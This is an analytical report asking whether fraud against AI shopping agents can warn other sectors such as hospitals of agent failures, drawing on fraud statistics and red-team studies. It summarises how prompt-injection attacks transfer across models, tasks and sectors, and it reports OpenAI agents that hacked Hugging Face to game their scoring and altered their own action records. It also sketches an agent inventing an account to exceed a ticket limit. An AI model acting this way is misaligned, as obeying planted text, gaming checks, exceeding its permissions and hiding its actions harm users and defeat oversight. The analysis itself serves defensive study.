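Merchants' estimates are much higher than the official rates. In a 2026 Merchant Risk Council survey commissioned by Visa and one of its subsidiaries, the average merchant reported that 3.5% of orders were fraudulent, more than 200 times the European card fraud rate by number of transactions. The European figure includes purchases in shops, where fraud is rarer, and the survey may include orders that merchants stopped before they lost anything.

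The 3.5% also can't be the same quantity as Visa's monitoring ratio, because the average merchant would then have more than twice the permitted level. The average of merchants' fraud rates can differ greatly from the fraud rate across all orders. If one shop has 10 fraudulent orders out of 100 and another has 100 out of 100,000, the average of their rates is about 5%, but only 0.11% of all the orders are fraudulent.

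### The missing rate for agents

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a chargeback rate for purchases made by agents. Chargeflow says no public dispute data exists for these purchases. Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026) claims that agent checkouts have higher chargeback rates in several categories, but gives no number. Without the rates and the number of purchases they are based on, the claim is almost worthless as evidence.

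A rate would be useful only with enough purchases behind it. Suppose that ordinary purchases have a chargeback rate of 0.1% and a shop wants to know whether its agent purchases have a rate of 0.2%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level), and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the power). The standard formula for the number of purchases in each group is:

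n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.85 × (0.001996 + 0.000999) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance and power. The shop needs this many purchases because chargebacks are rare. Even with 23,500 purchases in each group, it should expect only about 47 chargebacks from agents and 24 from people. A shop that already knows its ordinary rate from millions of sales would still need about 15,700 agent purchases.

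Few shops have had close to that number. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* counted 50,251 purchases by people ChatGPT sent to 973 shopping sites in the 12 months to early August 2025, an average of 52 per site. Two thirds of the purchases came in the last three months, but even at that pace the average site would have needed more than 160 years to reach 23,500.

The study covered people following links. Agent purchasing has grown enormously since then, so a large retailer may now have enough agent orders. Pooling orders across retailers would help more. The sites in the study together had more than 23,500 orders in those last three months. A payment company or card network could pool agent purchases in the same way if it could identify them.

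The effect also has to be large enough to detect. Fraudsters favour gift cards because they are easy to resell and thieves can spend them before a dispute arrives. The gift-card exchange Raise cut its chargeback rate from 0.53% to 0.29% over three years, according to PYMNTS's *Raise Cuts Chargebacks 45% and Nearly Ends Manual Fraud Reviews* (2026). Detecting a change of that size takes about 11,100 orders in each period. An early sign of attacks on agents would probably be smaller, and smaller differences take many more orders to detect. Telling 0.11% from 0.10%, for example, takes about 1.6 million orders in each group.

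A confirmed difference in dispute rates would still need an explanation. People who use agents may buy more expensive goods than other customers, or misunderstand more of their own purchases. Agents' honest mistakes could also lead to more disputes.

### Chatbot visitors and company surveys

The most specific public numbers concern chatbots. Riskified, a fraud-prevention company, reported in a press release that at one large ticketing merchant, visitors referred by chatbots were 2.3 times as risky as visitors from Google search. At an electronics merchant, they were 1.8 times as risky. Riskified also said that fully autonomous shopping agents hadn't yet reached mainstream use, so these figures mostly describe people who asked a chatbot for advice and then shopped themselves.

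Riskified doesn't define "risky". The word could mean confirmed fraud, or only a high score from the company's software, which may flag an unfamiliar kind of visitor. The release offers the two merchants as examples and gives no visitor counts. It also announces new Riskified products for managing agent orders, so the company had reason to choose striking cases.

Even if the 2.3 figure is accurate, it doesn't show that anyone fooled an agent. Fraudsters may just like using chatbots to find tickets. In that case, the figure would only describe who visits the site, and a hospital couldn't learn from it how its own agents would handle a malicious email.

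The release also describes "early signs" of a fraud that does involve agents. Resellers' agents buy up a shop's stock and offer it at higher prices through fraudulent storefronts, which other shoppers' agents might then recommend. That would combine the ticket-bot business with the fake shop from Visa's scenario. Riskified doesn't say how many cases there have been.

PYMNTS's *57% of Large Firms Report Bot or Agent Incidents or Losses* (2026), a survey of companies, combines bots with agents and incidents with losses in one figure. The 57% could include both a company whose website slowed down because of a conventional bot and one whose purchasing agent sent money to a thief. Bots troubled retailers long before language models could make purchases, so the figure might have been high even without AI agents.

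Asking for dollar losses introduces larger errors. *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) points out that most people lose nothing to cybercrime while a few lose a great deal, so a handful of answers can determine the total. In a survey of 1,000 people, a single claim of a $50,000 loss, which might be a lie or a misplaced decimal point, adds $50 to the average. Applied to 200 million adults, that adds $10 billion to the estimated national loss.

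Such errors don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. Someone who lost $50,000 and reports nothing lowers the estimate by as much as the false claim raises it, but far more people lost nothing and could wrongly report a loss. A yes-or-no question like the one behind the 57% avoids this problem because every answer counts equally, but it doesn't measure how much anyone lost.

*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson et al., 2012) separates what criminals earn from what victims lose and from what everyone spends on defence. These amounts can be very different. The paper compares the $2.7 million earned by the spam network in Herley's example with the more than $1 billion spent worldwide on spam prevention.

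Agents could produce the same imbalance. Suppose a retailer loses $10,900 a year to attacks on agents and pays two employees to check every agent order. Its fraud losses would look trivial, although with the employees' pay included, the attacks would be costing it many times that amount. If it stopped the checks, the losses might jump even if the agents stayed the same and thieves attacked them no more often.

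## How blocking, liability rules and missing labels distort the data

A company that blocks all agents has no losses from them, and the companies that thieves attack most have the most reason to block them. Losses from agents can therefore be low because few agents operate where attacks are common, even if agents are easy to fool. This is selection bias, because the recorded purchases aren't typical of all the purchases agents attempted.

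When heavily attacked shops block agents, the overall theft rate can fall even though the agents are as easy to fool as before. Suppose agents attempt a million purchases, half at shops where attackers reach 2% of purchases and half at shops where they reach 0.02%, and 0.5% of attacks succeed at both groups of shops. There would be about 50 thefts, nearly all at the heavily attacked shops, or 5 per 100,000 purchases. If those shops then turn away 90% of agents, the remaining 550,000 purchases include five or six thefts, or 1 per 100,000, which is an 80% drop. Dividing thefts by purchases doesn't correct the error, because most of the remaining purchases are at the safer shops.

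Blocking could also distort the data in the other direction, raising the loss rate for agents if large, careful retailers do most of it. Amazon, for example, blocks other companies' agents, and an agent that can't buy there may try an unfamiliar shop, where a fake is harder to recognise. To interpret a change in the loss rate, an analyst would need to know which companies admitted agents before and after the change.

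### Banks that turn agents away

On October 27, 2026, Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) told customers that it would block other companies' personal AI agents from online banking because of concerns about fraud and consumer harm, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). RBC told staff in a memo that agents might do more than customers expected and that the bank might be legally liable. The ban covers Meta's Muse, according to *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

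Bank of Montreal doesn't let AI agents use its digital services or carry out transactions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). MobileSyrup's *Canadian banks blocking AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) reports the same of CIBC and TD.

RBC's block applies to pages behind the customer's login. As announced, it doesn't stop an agent from paying a shop with an RBC card. Canadian figures on bank transfers may therefore contain almost no fraud against agents, while the card figures could contain a lot. RBC also said only a small portion of its customers used these tools, so any losses before the block would have been hard to spot in its totals.

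US banks were taking similar steps. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that major banks had detected unauthorised agents inside customer accounts and that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking them. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting agents too. PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) attributes its account to the same report but describes banks as "deleting" the agents, which Mills does not. A bank can end an agent's session, but the agent usually runs on its provider's computers, so it can try again or go to another bank.

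Most of these agents had the customer's permission and password. They were unauthorised because most banks require customers to log in themselves. In fraud statistics, "unauthorised" describes payments that the customer didn't approve, so a bank could truthfully report 100 unauthorised agents and no unauthorised payments.

The people Mills interviewed said some agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. But many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity, so it's unclear how often this happened. Morgan Stanley said it hadn't seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. None of these accounts gives the number of agents or documents a stolen sum.

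Blocking also discourages honest labelling. If a bank refuses every agent that identifies itself, an agent that passes for its user gets more done. The bank may then count fewer agents because they have become harder to recognise.

Many banks are moving towards a compromise that lets agents see accounts but not move money, the same access budgeting apps already have. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) describes this as the common position of the big US banks. Such access gives agents a reason to identify themselves and should prevent direct theft by transfer. An attacker could still trick the agent into revealing a balance or recent payments, which would help someone who later phones the customer pretending to be the bank. If that call succeeded, the loss would probably appear as an ordinary scam, with no sign that an agent had leaked the information.

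### Refused purchases

A refused purchase leaves no chargeback because there is no payment to reverse, whether the refusal stopped a thief or was a false decline that turned away an honest shopper's agent. A shop can therefore make its chargeback rate look excellent by refusing many good orders.

Suppose a shop receives 10,000 orders from agents, and 100 of them come from thieves using stolen cards. With no filter, the chargeback rate would be about 1%. The shop's filter refuses 3,000 orders, including 80 of the fraudulent ones. The remaining 7,000 orders lead to 20 chargebacks, a rate of 0.29%. But 2,920 of the 3,000 refusals, or 97%, are false declines. At Forter's average of $218 per agent order, the shop turns away about $637,000 of honest orders to stop about $17,000 of fraud. Some of the honest shoppers would come back and buy the goods themselves, which would make the damage even harder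 to see.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a law firm's briefing, gives a reason to expect many such refusals. When a cardholder disputes a purchase, the merchant needs evidence that the cardholder authorised it, and no accepted form of proof exists for a purchase that an agent started. Merchants are therefore likely to rely on their existing fraud scores, identity checks and bot detectors, which block agents. This prediction is plausible, but nobody seems to have published a false-decline rate for agents. Most merchants couldn't calculate one, because they can't clearly identify AI-driven traffic.

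A shop that can identify agents could estimate the fraud rate by accepting a random sample of the orders it would otherwise refuse. If the shop in the example accepted 10% of them, it would expect about 8 frauds among 300 orders, at a cost of roughly $1,700. The count could easily fall anywhere from 3 to 14 by chance, but even with 14 frauds, more than 95% of the sampled orders would be good.

A declined payment can also hide an agent's failure. Suppose a fake shop fools an agent, but the issuing bank recognises the shop and declines the payment. The shopper loses nothing and has nothing to dispute. A hospital considering the same model would want to know about this case, because its own agent might send patient records to an impostor with no bank in between to stop it.

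### Who pays, and who reports

People are more likely to report a loss if they expect to get the money back, so rules on who pays affect how many failures get reported and in which category.

The American and Visa rules described earlier will often treat a customer who gives an agent a card as having authorised what it buys. If the agent simply chose badly, the customer has little to gain from saying so and could benefit from describing the purchase as unauthorised or faulty. The bank has little reason to investigate a loss it doesn't bear. The agent's provider is best placed to find out what went wrong, but if it had to pay, it might prefer to blame a vague instruction.

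These rules may change, and any change would probably alter the number of complaints even if the agents stayed the same. According to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026), Congressman Bill Foster questioned in June 2026 whether the law was ready for payments that go wrong because of an agent. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining banks' liability policies for agents, including whether they are unfair. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, based on a survey of 100 senior finance and risk staff at online retailers, calls liability unresolved.

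American Express already takes a different approach by promising to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered with it ("standing behind the agents", as quoted in American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*). This gives customers a reason to report a plain mistake as a mistake, and registration should let the company identify which agent made it. American Express could therefore have better data on agent errors than its competitors, but the data would still leave out unregistered agents, which may well be less reliable.

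The case against such cover is that it invites false claims. A shopper who regrets buying a coat can say the agent misunderstood, and the company would struggle to disprove this without a record of the instruction. Covered customers may also check purchases less carefully before approving them.

Both effects could be large. Suppose that agents make a million purchases and get 10,000 of them wrong. Without cover, 10% of the affected customers complain, which gives 1,000 reports. With cover, 70% complain, and 0.3% of the other 990,000 customers make false claims:

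10,000 × 0.7 + 990,000 × 0.003 = 7,000 + 2,970 = 9,970

The total is now very close to the true number of errors, but only because the false claims, about 30% of all claims, happen to roughly offset the 3,000 real errors still missing. Reports have also risen tenfold with no change in the agents, so anyone using them as a leading indicator would have raised a false alarm in the month the cover began.

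Since October 2024, payment firms in Britain have had to reimburse most victims of scams that trick people into sending money by domestic bank transfer. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money split the cost. Reimbursement gives victims a reason to report the scam, and sharing the cost gives the receiving bank a reason to look for thieves among its own customers. To discourage careless or false claims, the rules let banks deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who were grossly negligent or took part in the fraud. Vulnerable customers have more protection from these exceptions.

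In the British figures, it is hard to separate a rise in reporting from a rise in fraud. Losses on approved transfers rose 22% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Both periods came after the new rules took effect in October 2024, so their introduction is unlikely to explain the whole increase, though more victims may have learned that they could claim. A comparison that began before that date would be even harder to interpret. The rules also don't cover card payments, which most shopping agents use. They were written for cases where a person is deceived, so it isn't clear how a bank should treat a customer whose agent was deceived.

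On balance, cover seems better for early warning, because a company can investigate a sample of claims and estimate how many are false, but it can't investigate failures that nobody reports. This only works if the company has better evidence than the customer's account.

### What a useful record would contain

Take the shopper who wanted a television that works with a games console for less than $500 and received an overpriced one that doesn't. To find out what went wrong, and to compare the case with others, an investigator would need six things:

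- **A mark that an agent acted.** Every agent purchase needs one, including those that nobody disputes, because otherwise there is no total to divide by.
- **The agent and its version.** Resistance to attack can change a great deal between versions of a model, so a failure in March may be irrelevant by June.
- **The user's instruction.** If the shopper never mentioned the console, the agent may have failed to ask, but nobody necessarily deceived it.
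- **The content the agent relied on.** A hidden sentence in a review would suggest an attack, while an accurate product page would suggest a mistake.
- **The outcome.** This includes delivery, refunds and disputes, as well as the payment.
- **The number of blocked attempts.** The record should separate purchases refused because they looked fraudulent from those refused because an agent made them. It should also count orders as well as attempts, since one persistent agent might retry the same order 20 times.

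The content an agent saw is probably the hardest of these to reconstruct later. A web page can change within minutes, and a fraudster can show agents a different page from the one people see. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026) notes that payment systems are designed to produce the same result from the same input, and that fraud controls and legal certainty depend on this. A language model may choose differently when given the same request again, so rerunning the purchase may not reveal why the first one went wrong.

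Investigators also need the content from purchases that went well. If 30% of both disputed and undisputed purchases involved a page with planted instructions, the instructions probably weren't causing the disputes.

In September 2026 six banks asked for part of this record. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) lists what they want to know. Tuoi Tre News' *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) names NatWest and Bank of America among the six. Revell's *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (2026) reports that the request was part of a set of principles for shopping agents, which the banks think could outpace consumer protections. Banks have their own interest in a good audit trail, since it would help them show that a loss was someone else's fault.

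*Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026) notes that payment companies had already started building their own systems. The table compares the banks' request with three of these systems as originally designed.

| Scheme | What it records |
|---|---|
| Six banks' proposal | What the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave, and what happened before and after payment |
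| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | A digital signature that identifies an approved agent to the shop and shows whether it came to browse or to pay |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | A payment token tied to a registered agent and to the customer's consent |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | Signed statements of the customer's request, the chosen items and price, and the agent's part in the payment |

The banks' proposal and Google's protocol come closest to the list above because both include the customer's request, which would help settle whether an agent exceeded its instructions. But a signed request and a signed basket wouldn't show that a planted sentence had led the agent to choose those items. The banks' wording about events before payment could be read to include the pages the agent visited, but nothing in the table explicitly calls for them. None of the four includes a count of blocked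 attempts.

An opinion piece in American Banker argues that agent identity should come first because everything else depends on it. Identity would help separate a customer's agent from a fraudster's script, but a correctly identified agent from a reputable company can still buy from a fake shop. Visa wants the identities of the user, agent and seller to be transparent, and the seller's identity matters most when the shop is fake.

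These schemes also record only the agents that take part. Most agent orders now go through ordinary web pages. Visa's signatures can work on those pages if the agent's provider and the shop both support them. An agent that fills in the checkout form as its user would may leave no sign that an agent placed the order.

Few shops have enough agent purchases to learn much from their own records, and separate standards could make those records hard to combine. Visa and Mastercard are working with the payment company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol (Adams, 2026, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*). About two dozen companies have joined another group that wants to standardise authorisation (Adams, 2026, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*). Bank Underground asks whether a central body should require agents to identify themselves.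 A requirement would produce more complete data than a voluntary scheme, because the providers with the worst records have the least reason to volunteer.

### Privacy, trade secrets and attackers

A full record would reveal a lot of private information. An instruction to an agent might mention a pregnancy, a debt or a home address, and the content the agent read might include other people's emails. The record would also have to be kept for as long as a dispute can arise, which can be more than a year.

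The agent's provider could keep the full record and give the bank only a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. In a dispute, the provider would hand over the relevant part and the bank would check that the code matched. Someone who obtained the code for a short instruction, such as "buy a pregnancy test", could guess the words and check them against it, so the provider should mix in a long random number before calculating the code. The method proves only that nobody changed the record afterwards. The software around the agent should write the record instead of the agent itself, because an attacker may have persuaded the agent to hide what it did.

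Companies have commercial reasons to keep their failure rates secret. An independent body could collect figures from several providers and publish only the total, but that wouldn't hide much in such a concentrated market. Meta's Muse places about half of the agent orders that Forter tracks, so the total would depend heavily on Meta's figure. If only two companies supplied data, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. Regulators could receive the separate figures in confidence, but shoppers and hospitals would still be unable to compare agents.

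Publishing the details of attacks could also teach attackers. A planted instruction that works on one model may work on another, and a shop that reveals exactly what triggers a refusal shows thieves how to avoid one. Counts, dates and broad types of attack are much safer to publish than the text of the instructions. Providers could share that text privately with each other immediately and publish it after they have fixed the weakness.

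That delay is a problem for early warning. A hospital can't test its billing agent against an attack it knows only as "hidden text, 40 cases in October". It needs the wording, preferably before thieves use the same attack on hospitals, so any private sharing scheme would have to include organisations outside shopping and payments.

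## Which findings carry over to other sectors

Fraud against shopping agents can serve as an early warning for other sectors only if AI agents generally share the weaknesses that thieves find. Suppose a planted sentence makes a shopping agent buy an overpriced television. The same sentence might work on a shopping agent that runs on another company's model, which is transfer across models. A reworded version might make the original model forward an email, which is transfer across tasks. Transfer across sectors requires more, because a hospital's agent has different permissions, different people check its work, and its attackers may want something other than money.

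Evidence that an attack works across models is weak evidence that it works across tasks, which is in turn weak evidence that it works across sectors. An attack could work on every shopping agent and still be useless against a hospital if outsiders can't get text to the hospital's agent or the agent can't do much harm. Most published experiments vary the model, and some vary the task. None seems to have tested whether an attack that works in one real sector also works in another.

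### The same attack on another model

After the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the red-team competition in which agents had to hide what they did, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models in the competition and two others. They kept the scenario and attack text the same. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL, with the other models in between.

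Attacks carried over much better from strong models to weak ones than the other way round. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5 0% of the time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the same asymmetry for the 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge and adds that models from one developer tend to share weaknesses. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that, on average, 82.5% of successful attacks on GPT-5 also worked on other models, compared with 39.1% of those on DeepSeek-R1.

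A thief who attacks in bulk can profit from the weakest popular agents without beating the strongest, which limits how well fraud works as an early warning for other sectors. His methods would be a serious warning to a hospital that runs a similarly weak model, but they would probably fail against a robust one. A single confirmed theft from a very robust shopping agent might therefore deserve more attention than 1,000 thefts from a weak one.

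The competition may also overstate how well attacks transfer, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others. If someone developed an attack on an easy model and then found that it also worked on Opus 4.5, the rerun would count it as an Opus attack that transfers to the easy model. The two added models give a cleaner test, since nobody in the competition could practise on them. The attacks still worked 16% of the time on one of these, Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was in the competition. The gap doesn't measure the effect of reuse, because Gemini 3 Pro may simply be more robust.

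Automated attacks avoid the problem of participants copying each other. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes web pages with deceptive pop-ups that the researchers refined against one small open model. They selected pages that worked very well on that model and tested them, unchanged, on two other models with the same defences, where the pages worked between 84% and 95% of the time. An attacker can therefore prepare on a free model without touching the target before the attack, although an average page would work less often than the selected ones.

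### The same trick for another purpose

The best-known evidence for transfer across tasks is a template from the Arena that worked on 21 of 41 target behaviours and on nine models. The template described the agent as being inside a simulation with a control panel, and needed only small changes to suit each behaviour. Dziemian and colleagues found it by grouping successful attacks with very similar wording. All 63 attacks in that group came from one participant.

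One participant's template worked on 21 of the 41 behaviours, but its success rate is unknown because the researchers grouped only successful attacks. The template failed on about half the behaviours if the participant tried it on all 41, but it worked on most of those attempted if the participant tried only 25. In either case, it got agents to misbehave in 21 different situations, so the weakness can't be specific to one task. The next most widely used template worked on eight behaviours.

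One attack template from the 2025 challenge had a blank space for the harmful request, so the same wording could be reused for different tasks. It produced violations in 58% of all the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and in 33% on both Llama 3.3 70B and Command-R. The behaviours came from areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support. However, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes most successful attacks as highly tailored to one behaviour and one model, and the three models above are now very old.

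How an agent works also affects which tricks succeed. The Arena tested agents that used tools, coding agents and agents that operated a screen, and only one strategy ranked in the top three against more than one of these types. Hospital security staff could therefore learn from attacks on shopping agents that planted text is dangerous, but might prepare for the wrong kind.

### From software to shopping

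In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this across sectors. They used only software tasks to train a language model to write planted instructions, then also tried it on shopping and everyday tasks. The trained attacker wrote new text for each task, so the experiment measures whether its skill carried over, not whether a particular message did. The table gives its success rates against two OpenAI models.

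| Kind of task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one try | GPT-5.6 Luna, ten tries | GPT-5.6 Terra, one try | GPT-5.6 Terra, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 80.3% | 96.1% | 29.2% | 58.3% |
| Daily life | 75.9% | 97.0% | 17.9% | 45.0% |
| Shopping | 51.8% | 87.8% | 7.9% | 31.7% |

The attacker's skill clearly carried over to other sectors, but it was less effective there, and the drop was larger against the tougher model. Part of the drop is probably an artefact of training the attacker only on software tasks. That can't explain why shopping was harder than daily life, since both were new to the attacker. Shopping may be less like software, or agents may be more careful with purchases, as Chen and colleagues suggested for finance.

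The experiment started with software, so it doesn't show whether an attacker who learns on shops can then attack software or hospitals, which is what we would like to know for early warning. If shopping agents really are more careful, that attacker might do even better elsewhere, but this experiment can't confirm it.

The DTap results for 14 simulated domains allow a rough check of whether the agents that resist attacks best in finance also resist them best elsewhere. The eight agents' rankings in finance have a correlation of 0.62 with their rankings in legal work, 0.40 with coding and 0.24 with medical services, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With only eight agents, correlations this large could easily arise by chance.

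A hospital that chose an agent by the finance results would have picked Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest attack success rate in finance but the third-highest of the eight agents in medical services. Chen and colleagues used different attacks in each domain, which may explain some of the mismatch. But a shop's or bank's security record also depends on the attacks it faced, so even an excellent record may not predict how secure the same agent would be in a hospital.

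### A health-records agent and a software agent

Two very different agents show what a hospital or a software company could learn from shopping. The table describes typical versions of each.

| | Shopping agent | Health-records agent | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text from outsiders** | Reviews, product pages, sellers' messages | Referral letters, patients' messages | Documentation, bug reports, comments in shared code |
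| **Permissions** | Spends one person's money | Opens or changes many patients' records | Runs commands, changes code, may reach stored passwords |
| **Undoing the harm** | A bank can often reverse the payment | Staff can correct a record but can't take back a disclosure | Developers can restore old code but can't recover a stolen secret |
| **Attackers' likely aims** | Money or goods | Private information, false insurance claims | Passwords, access to other systems, sabotage |
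| **Oversight** | The shopper, the merchant and the bank | Clinicians and records staff | Reviewers and automated tests |

All three agents can mistake text they should only read for an instruction they should follow. In the 2025 challenge, planted text led to confidentiality breaches 29.8% of the time and to prohibited actions 36.8% of the time. The two rates are similar enough to suggest that a model that buys something because of instructions planted in a review may also leak a record because of instructions planted in a letter.

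The agents can also misjudge who has the authority to ask for something. In one scenario from that challenge, a medical clerk's agent had access to the records of 100 patients. The attacker, an ordinary user, tried to get another patient's file, which the agent's instructions told it never to open. A shop faces nearly the same problem when a caller asks its agent to send another customer's order to a new address, so an identity check that works for the shop would be worth trying at the hospital.

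Oversight is less likely to carry over. When a shopping agent goes wrong, the issuing bank can still refuse the payment, using information that the attacker can't edit. Several medical agents checking each other wouldn't give a hospital the same protection. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) points out that text planted in a patient's record reaches all of them at once, so no agent sees a clean version. Telling the agents to be careful with outside text, or marking where it begins and ends, makes such attacks less successful but doesn't stop them.

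The harm can also take a different form in medicine. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) warns that planted text in clinical language can influence treatment decisions or supply invented evidence. A security program may have no forbidden action to detect, because recommending a treatment is the agent's job. The nearest equivalent in shopping is Visa's fake shop with its fake bargain. A hospital might therefore learn more from how often such shops deceive shopping agents than from how often the agents follow hidden commands.

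The Arena included a software scenario in which an agent asked to fix a bug could be directed to insert a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to get in later. The developer would receive working code that passes the tests for the bug, and may be satisfied with it. The company might then distribute the backdoor to thousands of customers before anyone noticed. A single bad purchase can't spread like this, so losses in shopping are a poor guide to how large losses in software could be.

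### Failures without a thief

Fraud data would miss some of the most worrying failures even if every model shared the same weaknesses. A spy who gets an agent to copy a confidential contract hopes nobody will find out, and a saboteur who makes an agent delete a database may not make any money from it. Both can use the same planted instructions as a thief, so red-team tests of shopping agents are still somewhat relevant to espionage and sabotage. Counts of fraud are not, because spies and saboteurs choose their targets for different reasons than thieves do.

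Other failures need no outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that it had meant to keep apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of that AI-evaluation organisation and a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

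Many of the agents had been working on tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the scoring worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined in regardless. METR also found that some had altered parts of the records of their own actions, though only on a small scale. The investigators concentrated on about a week of activity and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, so the exact numbers are less certain than the general account.

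Even perfect figures on card fraud from the first half of 2026 would have shown no sign that OpenAI's agents would hack Hugging Face. Nobody had planted an instruction or was trying to steal money, and there was no cardholder to complain about a strange charge. OpenAI didn't learn of the break-in until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

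Similar behaviour could occur in ticketing and go unrecorded. Suppose a fan asks an agent for six concert tickets and the site allows four per customer. The agent opens a second account under an invented name and buys all six. It has broken the rules to reach its goal, as the OpenAI agents did, but the fan is happy and the site has been paid in full. People file complaints and chargebacks when they have lost something, so those records can't be used to detect an agent that misbehaves on its user's behalf.

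Fraud-heavy sectors may still give useful early warning of one class of failure, which is attacks by outsiders who want money and who reach the agent through text it reads. Flu surveillance can't detect food poisoning, but health authorities still find it worth paying for. However, covering only this class makes these sectors a weaker indicator of agent failures in general.

In the earlier worked example, 10 of 100 sectors were heading for serious failure, and a signal raised the estimated risk from 10% to 31%. Now suppose that thieves cause only five of the 10 failures and that the signal has nothing to do with the other five. It would appear in four of the first five (80%) and, by chance, in one of the others (20%). Together with the 18 false alarms, that makes 23 signals:

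P(failure | signal) = 5 / 23 ≈ 22%

P(failure | no signal) = 5 / 77 ≈ 6.5%

A signal would still more than double the estimated risk. The absence of a signal would be much less reassuring, because it would lower the estimate only to 6.5%, compared with about 3% in the original example. A hospital could reasonably tighten security when fraud against shopping agents rises, but it would be a mistake to relax security because fraud was low.

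### Borrowing defences from fraud detection

Payment companies have decades of experience detecting fraud, so their methods might carry over even where their loss figures don't. When they judge a payment, they usually also consider how quickly payments are coming, whether the recipient is new and what happened just before.

*A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing the same for agents. Each time an agent proposes an action, a small program uses 42 features to score the whole interaction so far. Depending on the score, it allows the action, restricts it (for example, by asking a person to confirm) or blocks it. Reading a sensitive file and emailing an unfamiliar address might each be innocent, but doing both in quick succession would raise the score.

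The program was tested on synthetic interactions, 12,000 in all, generated from templates of office work such as retrieving files, writing emails and browsing the web. The final test used 2,400 of these, half of them attacks, and the program prevented 92% of the attacks. Each check took 4.6 milliseconds, about a ninth of the time needed by detectors based on a language model. In a separate comparison, the features borrowed from fraud detection prevented 87% of attacks by themselves, and removing them from the full program reduced its score from 94% to 76%.

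That is encouraging for the idea, but the test favored the method. All the attacks followed four patterns, and several of the features were designed specifically to catch them. The templates also spread each attack over several steps, so a detector that looked at one message at a time was bound to do badly. A real attacker could use a different pattern. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data can't reflect the full variety of real attacks.

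Half of the test interactions were attacks, whereas in real use almost none would be. The program caught 66% of the steps that belonged to attacks, and 90% of its alarms were correct. If about half of the steps in the test came from attacks, it flagged roughly 7% of the harmless ones. If one step in 1,000 belonged to an attack in real use, then out of a million steps the program would flag 660 of the 1,000 attack steps and about 73,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. A company could set a higher threshold, but the program would then miss more attacks.

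Ordinary hospital work might trigger even more false alarms. A clerk who opens a patient's file and emails it to a specialist at another hospital for the first time is doing legitimate work that looks just like one of the four attack patterns. In shopping, the problem would instead be missed fraud. An agent deceived by a fake shop searches, compares prices and pays, as it does for any other purchase, so its sequence of actions would give the program little to detect.

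Another defence did badly outside the synthetic data it was tuned on. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, examined a detector that measures how much of a model's attention moves from the user's request to outside text. Its developers had reported that it needed no retraining for new material. On simulated banking and workplace-messaging tasks, it did little better than chance with most models, apparently because the documents that agents read are much longer than the examples used to tune it. An improved version did better, provided it was trained on data from the setting where it would be used.

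*AlignSentinel* (2026) has a more hopeful result. Its detector still worked well when the researchers trained it on one group of domains, including shopping and coding, and tested it on another that included messaging and social media. Neither group included healthcare, and all the domains came from the researchers' own benchmark, which probably made them more alike than a real shop and a real hospital.

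A hospital will have few examples of attacks on its own agent until someone attacks it. Card issuers can keep correcting their filters because customers report bad charges every day, but a patient whose record has leaked may never know. The hospital would have to pay a red team to produce examples, which would again raise the problem of artificial data.

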